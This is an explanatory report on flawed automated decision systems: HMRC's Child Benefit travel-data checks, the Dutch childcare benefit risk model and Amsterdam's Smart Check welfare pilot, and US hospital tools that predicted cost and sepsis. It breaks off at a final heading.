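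A cross-government board approved the wider use of the travel data in July 2025, based on the pilot's results. HMRC had since changed the procedure and decided to move the safeguard used in the pilot, but it had not told the board because it regarded the changes as internal matters. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and an internal audit in December 2025 found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes.

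### What the rollout found

The National Audit Office compared the pilot and the rollout using all the matches HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check cleared. The rollout figures are as of April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
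| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The number of entitled claimants who lost payments rose tenfold, from 1,411 to 14,156. Most of the increase came from HMRC opening 6.5 times as many enquiries. The share of enquiries that fell on entitled people also rose, from 39% to 59%.

An upfront payroll check would have spared roughly 5,300 of the 14,156. The other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments anyway, because the check did not clear them. Suspending payments first, a practice HMRC had carried over from the pilot, therefore did more damage than the missing check, which received most of the blame.

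Much of the criticism also concerned Northern Ireland. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there, and 744 of the claimants (90%) were eligible, though they made up only about 5% of all the eligible claimants affected. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had included perhaps 140 cases from Northern Ireland, too few to reveal the problem. An error rate near 90% would be visible in 140 cases if someone examined them separately, but the payroll check may have already removed many of those cases.

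The split between eligible and ineligible is less certain than the table suggests. During the rollout HMRC began to let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The auditors think this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some ineligible people may have kept their benefit. HMRC also ended the claims of people who never replied, some of whom may have been entitled. Its count of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, after Marks told MPs that about 5,600 people who had not responded were deemed to have left the country.

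### Reconciling the published figures

HMRC, ministers and the auditors have published several figures for the number of people wrongly suspended.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (14,994) | 30 November 2025 | People found eligible so far, plus, by mistake, cases that HMRC had screened out without opening an enquiry |
| 71% (17,048) | End of December 2025 | The same, with the same mistake |
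| "Over 8,000" | April 2026 | Apparently the 8,829 people found eligible after an enquiry, without those whom the payroll check cleared |
| 59% (14,156) | April 2026 | Both groups |
| 61% (14,400) | 27 July 2026 | Both groups, with nearly all cases closed |

The 63% comes from a minister's written answer. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* compared that figure with 46% for the pilot. The 46% includes the 527 people whom the payroll check removed before they lost any money, so it overstates the harm in the pilot. Marks gave MPs the 71% in January. HMRC found the counting mistake afterwards, according to a summary of its March letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In another letter in September, Marks (2026) gave corrected totals of 10,800 for November and 12,800 for December, each about 4,200 lower than the original.

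Those corrected totals are 45% and 54% of all enquiries, many of which were still open. The final 61% is close to the original 63% only by coincidence, because HMRC had counted too many people too early.

The early figures also understated the share of claimants who were ineligible. In January Marks reported that HMRC had confirmed only 5% as ineligible, and the committee's chair remarked that this was a lot of pain for so little. Marks predicted that the share would settle between 30% and 50%, which it did. Entitled parents tend to reply quickly because they want their money back, while people who have emigrated often don't reply at all, so entitled parents are overrepresented among the first cases to close.

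### Why the problem surfaced within weeks

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries within three months of starting, whereas Robodebt continued for almost three years after its faults became public. Parents notice quickly when a regular payment doesn't arrive, and they have a reason to ring. Calls to HMRC about the checks rose from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 2,798 in the week beginning 20 October, and exceeded 22,500 in total by February. Newspapers and MPs began taking up the complaints in mid-October.

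In an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC had defended immediate suspension partly because it would prompt people to make contact. People did call, and their calls exposed the error, but only after they had lost income.

The fault was also easy to correct. HMRC used payroll records it already held to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November, without waiting for evidence from claimants. HMRC could admit the mistake and keep the scheme, whereas Robodebt's savings depended on averaging.

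HMRC could still have noticed the problem sooner. It opened only 200 to 400 enquiries in most weeks until mid-September, and those weeks could have served as a second pilot. But claimants had a month to reply, and when HMRC began to expand the checks it had closed only about 240 of its first 2,000 enquiries. It had no direct measure of how claimants were faring, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October but still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

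HMRC stopped at the end of the month. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored. By the end of December it had settled 93% of the claims that proved eligible, but it could not tell the auditors how long people had typically gone without money. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC cites this low total in its defence, but the total is a poor measure of the harm because HMRC compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress.

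### The case for the checks

HMRC's older methods missed people who left the country without telling any part of the department. Using travel data, it found about 9,300 ineligible claimants and estimates that it saved £60 million. The obvious alternative, asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, would have put a smaller burden on each of millions of families.

HMRC had expected £128 million in the first year from 20,475 ineligible claims. Both the forecast and the result average about £6,300 per claim, so the shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible people, partly because HMRC paused the work. At current rates, £6,300 is about four and a half years of benefit for one child, which suggests that the estimate covers several years of payments. HMRC also forecast a return of £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 minimum the government usually expects, but it made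 that forecast before the failed rollout and did not include the cost of repairing it.

Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said the episode should not discourage HMRC from seeking new ways to reduce fraud and error. His office criticised the governance of the checks and recommended that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it cannot staff a project as planned.

### The second rollout

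HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, which it raised to 100 in the second half of April. It put the payroll check back at the start and added ferry and rail records. It also excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and parents whose absence came before the child's birth. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it decides. The first form has 15 questions, and claimants answer only those that apply to them.

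A weekly cap limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. In 2025 HMRC took about 11 weeks to recognise the problem, and by then it had opened about 13,600 enquiries. With a cap of 50 a week, it would have opened about 550. But fewer cases also mean fewer calls from claimants, so a fault may take longer to notice. HMRC compensated by having a separate team check every case and by ringing claimants to ask about their experience.

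Marks reported in September that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650, with the claimant found ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. By September HMRC had also ended the trial phase and made the checks routine. It had again expanded the checks before most of the results were in, and the first rollout had shown how much early results can change. An error does less harm this time, because an entitled claimant who replies promptly has to deal with a letter but doesn't lose any income.

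Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the roughly £350 million the government had forecast over five years. HMRC proposes to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel history, as it did by accident in 2025, but with a safeguard for parents whose absence came before their claim. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a separate parliamentary inquiry into how government should manage the risks of such trials. Child Benefit fraud and error was still £270 million in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026). Marks does not expect the checks to affect that estimate until the accounts for 2027–28.

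## Dutch welfare fraud models: the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on a childcare benefit, and in January 2021 the government resigned over it. The tax authority used a model that learned from past cases, unlike the Australian and British agencies, which only matched records. The model probably selected only a minority of the victims, although journalists often describe the affair as a scandal caused by an algorithm. A wrong score would also have done far less damage without the rules that officials and judges applied afterwards. Amsterdam later built a welfare model meant to avoid these mistakes, tested it on real applicants and gave it up.

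### The risk classification model

The childcare benefit covers between 33.3% and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, with the highest rates for the poorest families. About 583,000 households receive it. The tax authority pays in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends, so an early mistake can turn into a debt. In 2013, amid political anger about a gang that had collected benefits in the names of people it brought over from Bulgaria, the authority began using what it called the risk classification model. The most detailed account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

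Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It then compared every new application, and every change to an existing one, with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. It gave each one a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. Each month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores by hand, but they could not see which indicators had produced a score. A check usually involved a request for documents and could delay the payment. The head of the benefits office told investigators that the purpose was to catch errors early and so spare families large repayments later.

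One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreigners can claim the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model did not include lawful residence as an indicator. Surviving records show that the tax authority used the citizenship indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the authority says it had used it since 2013. Being foreign raised the score, but could not produce a high score without other indicators. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The tax authority says it dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

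The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. The government later argued that a yes-or-no question about citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) rejects this argument because the answer changed a person's score, and so their chance of being investigated. The training examples may also have introduced bias. They reflected the office's earlier judgments, so the model could learn the office's prejudices along with its knowledge, a problem that also affects predictive policing.

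### How many victims the model selected

At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent staff about 8,400 applications between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. The monthly figure comes from employees' statements and may have been different in the early years. Estimates of the number of falsely accused parents range from about 26,000 to 35,000, so even if every selected application had ended in a false accusation, the model would account for less than a third of these parents. The authority also demanded full repayment from parents before the model existed, for example from the clients of a childminding agency that investigators raided in 2009.

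Many of the others came under suspicion through group investigations. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to find childcare agencies and middlemen who organised fraud. When the team suspected an agency, its clients could become suspects too. In the best-known case, the authority classed 317 clients of an Eindhoven agency as fraudsters in 2014, although visits to the agency's childminders had found no evidence of fraud. Almost all of these parents had dual nationality, and the model would have counted those with a Dutch passport as Dutch.

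Officials in these investigations looked up nationalities themselves, using a database query and a spreadsheet. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, at least 40 times as many people as the alert covered. The data protection authority also found this discriminatory.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Amnesty International, whose report is mainly about the model, calls it a small but important part of the affair.

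### A penalty out of all proportion to the fault

Parents under investigation had to prove their entitlement, as people did under Robodebt, and often could not find out which document the tax authority thought was missing. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so if a parent left a signature off the childcare contract, or paid their own share of the fees late or not quite in full, it could stop the benefit and reclaim everything it had already paid.

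Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year, and each pays €80 too little of its own share. If the benefit covered its usual percentage of the fees paid, each family would have to repay a small amount.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs covered | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Family's own share | €480 | €8,004 |
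| Overpayment caused by the missing €80 | €77 | €27 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing reading | €11,520 | €3,996 |

In both cases the demand is 150 times the overpayment. The poorer family must repay almost three times as much as the richer one for the same fault, because it had received more in benefits.

Officials then treated the size of the debt as evidence of guilt. Drawing on the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, Amnesty International describes a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Officials applied it by default, without checking intent, to parents whom they had marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. They used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans. Yet the size of the debt depended largely on the all-or-nothing rule, not on the parent's conduct. Both families in the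 table would be over the threshold because of €80.

Parents with this label could not get the standard payment plan, under which people paid what they could afford for two years and the authority then stopped collecting. A family able to spare €100 a month would have paid €2,400 under the plan. Without it, the low-income family in the example owed €11,520 at once, which would take more than nine and a half years to pay off at €100 a month.

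Families fell behind on rent and mortgages, and some lost their homes. Parents lost jobs, fell ill or got divorced. The authorities took children from some families into care, though it is hard to tell how often the debts were the reason, because children from poor families are taken into care more often anyway.

Halving the model's error rate would have halved the number of parents exposed to this treatment by its mistakes. A proportionate rule would have cut the low-income family's bill from €11,520 to €77 and also protected the parents the model never selected.

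### Courts, warnings and money

Appeals rarely helped, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, supported the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. It then reversed itself and held that the tax authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate. Under Robodebt, by contrast, several tribunal members had set debts aside years before the scheme ended.

Officials received repeated warnings but did not change the policy. Four government advisory bodies pointed out in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, reported that the authority was acting wrongly. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and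 did not use nationality to select people for checks. The head of the benefits office conceded in April 2019 that this statement had been wrong or incomplete.

Like the Australian government, the authority had a financial reason to continue. According to Amnesty International, the authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw made the affair widely known in September 2018. In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, Computable reported.

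### Compensation and its own errors

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. About 69,600 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. Officials had completed the full assessments by March 2026, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament. *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2026), the government's answers to the house's finance committee, puts the budget at €11.3 billion over several years. About 60% of recognised victims received the €30,000 minimum after a full assessment.

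The compensation scheme has also misclassified parents. A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, according to *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, that comes to at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. Some of the parents who were first turned away and later accepted may be among those recognised by mistake.

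Like full repayment, a flat payment makes a large sum depend on a yes-or-no classification, so each mistake is expensive. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the wrongly recognised parents, and that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

Parents with larger losses can claim more, and many are still waiting. Palmen, the lawyer who raised the alarm in 2017, is now the minister responsible for compensation. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that she told parliament in September 2026 that the foundation handling many of the claims was completing about 300 a month. She said it needed to reach at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The cost to the state may also grow, because a court in The Hague held it liable,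 in a ruling published on 25 November, for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### Amsterdam designs Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 for a different benefit, the general welfare payments that the city administers. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw jointly investigated the project. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and ran their tests on its confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the technical analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes MIT Technology Review's account.

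In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each new welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city's Smart Check model was meant to replace the caseworker's initial screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

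Smart Check's designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

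The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics, but still asked it to stop the project in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

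### The bias the city found, and how it defined fairness

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens than people who were, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The designers had withheld nationality and gender from the model, but other characteristics evidently carried some of the same information.

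The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

How unfair a model looks depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
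| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure and foreigners on the other three. The city chose to equalise the third, reasoning that every group should bear the same burden of needless investigations.

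Because of that choice, a model could meet the city's definition exactly and still wrongly flag blameless non-Dutch applicants more often than blameless Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in these data and 60% of the others deserved investigation. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure on the third measure to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Those wrong flags would all fall on the 40% of non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate. About 34% of that group would be flagged, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts.

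When groups differ in this way, no model that makes mistakes can treat them equally on every reasonable measure. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The 47% and 60% are also uncertain, because they rest on staff judgments that the city admitted were partly subjective.

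### Reweighting

The city tried to remove the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff found problems with 40 Western and 60 non-Western applications. In the usual form of the technique, each Western problem case counts as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83. These weights are swapped for applications without problems. Each group then appears to have 50 problem cases out of 100, so the model gains less from using characteristics that only help distinguish the groups.

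On the earlier applications, reweighting made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew after reweighting. The gap between Dutch and other applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

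Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat two large groups equally and still be unfair to smaller groups within them. The model might be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such biases are also harder to detect because there are fewer cases to test in each smaller group.

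### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

The threshold partly explains this. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city had set the threshold using unusually suspicious files and then applied it to everyone. Robodebt produced a larger share of wrong flags in the same way. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations.

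The change in bias is harder to explain. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had also tended to wrongly flag the same groups. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

Some of it could also be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would mean 146 women were wrongly flagged. A model that treated men and women identically would produce a gap at least that large in about 8% of pilots of this size. The actual numbers may differ, but three months of applications were too few to measure moderate gaps precisely. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing.

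According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human review alongside the model. De Koning could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social policy, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

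### Did the safeguards work?

Amsterdam's safeguards arguably worked. The city planned from the start to measure both bias and accuracy, tested the model on people it could not harm, limited the live trial to a few months and stopped when the results were poor. The trial exposed at most about 1,600 applicants to the model's errors. A flag also did less damage than in the childcare scandal because it led to an investigation, not automatically to a refusal or a debt. Investigations are still intrusive, however, and can delay money that people need.

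De Zwart and the Participation Council think the city should never have begun the project. De Zwart objects to using other people's past behaviour to judge what an applicant will do, a problem that adjusting the data cannot fix. The Participation Council had raised the possibility of discrimination before the pilot, but the city went ahead. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, has asked whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact people in person.

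Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot returned the decision to caseworkers whom the city itself had found to be biased, which is a difficulty for both views. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so.

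The results justified stopping the project, because a model that flags more people and finds problems no more reliably offers no benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination. The results do not prove that a model with a better threshold and more testing would also have failed. A successful pilot could not have resolved de Zwart's objection, which doesn't depend on the error rate. The safeguards worked only because someone with the authority to end the project did so, and the childcare scandal had made continuing unusually risky politically.

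Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applications again. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues that discrimination can be established only after it has happened, and that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

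## Hospital prediction tools: the wrong target and the unnoticed failure

Unlike Amsterdam, which measured its model's errors before relying on it, American health systems used two prediction tools widely for years before outside researchers found serious faults in them. One tool chose patients for extra care, and the other warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both were statistical models fitted to past cases, and both predicted the wrong thing. The first predicted how much a patient's care would cost, when the hospital wanted to know how ill the patient was. The second was meant to find sepsis that doctors might miss, but it predicted the cases they had recognised.

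### A score that predicted cost

Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to find patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores.

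The study used the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model used the previous year's claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, and excluded race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's own doctor to consider enrolment.

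| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups, but Black patients with the same score were sicker, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

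The health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some Black patients found it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, trusted doctors less, or met with discrimination. Sick people who receive less care cost less, so even an accurate forecast of cost ranks them too low for need. Better data or a better algorithm would not have helped, because the mistake was choosing to predict cost instead of need.

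Comparing selection rates alone would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically put forward, so the score appeared to favour them. But they had more chronic illnesses on average (1.9 against 1.2), and selecting patients by illness would have raised their share further.

### How a cut-off widens the gap

As in the selection stages described earlier, a given bias excludes more people when the cut-off is stricter, and this programme's cut-off was very strict. Suppose two groups are equally ill and their scores follow a bell curve, but the model scores the second group a quarter of a standard deviation too low.

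| Cut-off, set on the first group | First group above it | Second group above it | Second group's rate relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 45% | 45% | 35% | 79% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 6.3% | 63% |
| Top 3% | 3% | 1.7% | 55% |

The bias removes about a fifth of the second group's places when the cutoff is near the middle of the curve and nearly half when it is at the top, where few people are far above the cutoff and many are just below it. Real medical costs are more lopsided than a bell curve, so these figures are only an illustration. They do show why a moderate scoring error is a serious problem in a programme for the sickest few.

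Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect at the real cut-off, the 97th percentile. They replaced healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result is the study's best known, but it overstates what a corrected score could achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not available to any model in advance.

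Their second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could do. They trained three new models on the same patients, each with a different target, and looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients who were not in the training data.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
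| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected. The programme was meant to find sick patients, and the illness model did this better, although it was worse at finding expensive ones.

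Doctors had the final say on enrolment and could in principle have corrected the score. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that the study's own test could not distinguish from chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%. (Experiments on how far reviewers lean on a machine's advice come later.)

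A 2016 evaluation by the Society of Actuaries missed the fault. It covered the ten most widely used scores, including this one, but measured how well they predicted cost. Because the model used cost as its proxy too, the evaluation could not reveal that the proxy was wrong.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer planned to build on this in a later release.

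It is hard to say how many health systems still select patients by predicted cost. In 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* still described the tools used for this selection as "often" designed to predict future spending, a general description rather than a count. Checking for the problem has become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, presents a method that can identify the least biased of several targets using 1,024 patient records, 3% of the data available. But someone must first suspect that the target is biased and supply alternatives to compare it with.

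### The Epic sepsis model

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of all US patients, released a model that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. By 2021, 170 customers running hundreds of hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

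That year a University of Michigan team including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published what they described as the first independent validation. They compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and the Michigan team found 63%.

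The hospital's threshold for an alert was a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The published figures imply the following results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, often enough for staff to start ignoring the alerts.

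Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the tool as a hospital should, and that their low threshold suited a rapid response team trying to flag many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

The researchers and Epic both cited the same 183 cases, in which the model raised an alert and doctors had not given antibiotics promptly. The researchers stressed that these were only 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic's statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, called them patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The model raised 38 alerts for each such case. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and whether staff still take alerts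 seriously after so many.

Some evidence also favoured the tool. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the system was associated with 4% lower sepsis mortality, though the association could have other causes. The Michigan study measured how well the score ranked patients, not whether they survived, so both results could be right.

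### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians recognised and when they recognised them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

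The original model even counted antibiotics among its inputs. A patient on antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, so this input makes the model more accurate on paper, but the doctor who prescribed the drug doesn't need the warning. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 hospital patients that measured the effect of timing:

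| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The model ranked patients well after doctors had begun to act, but barely better than chance before then, when a warning would have been most useful. As with the cost score, the developer had treated records of the care people received as records of what was wrong with them.

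### How it spread before anyone outside measured it

Epic supplied the model as part of software that hospitals already ran. The Michigan team complained that vendors of such tools keep their performance documents confidential. Epic disputed this, saying that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures. But those figures used Epic's definition of sepsis, and a hospital that wanted its own figures needed staff who could produce them. The model could also fail unnoticed, because a missed case triggers no alert and the doctor who eventually diagnoses it has no reason to think of the software.

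A good result at one hospital is also weak evidence that a model will work well at the next. In a 2023 study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, so it helped least where the patients were sickest. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 65%, so the Michigan result was typical.

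### The second version

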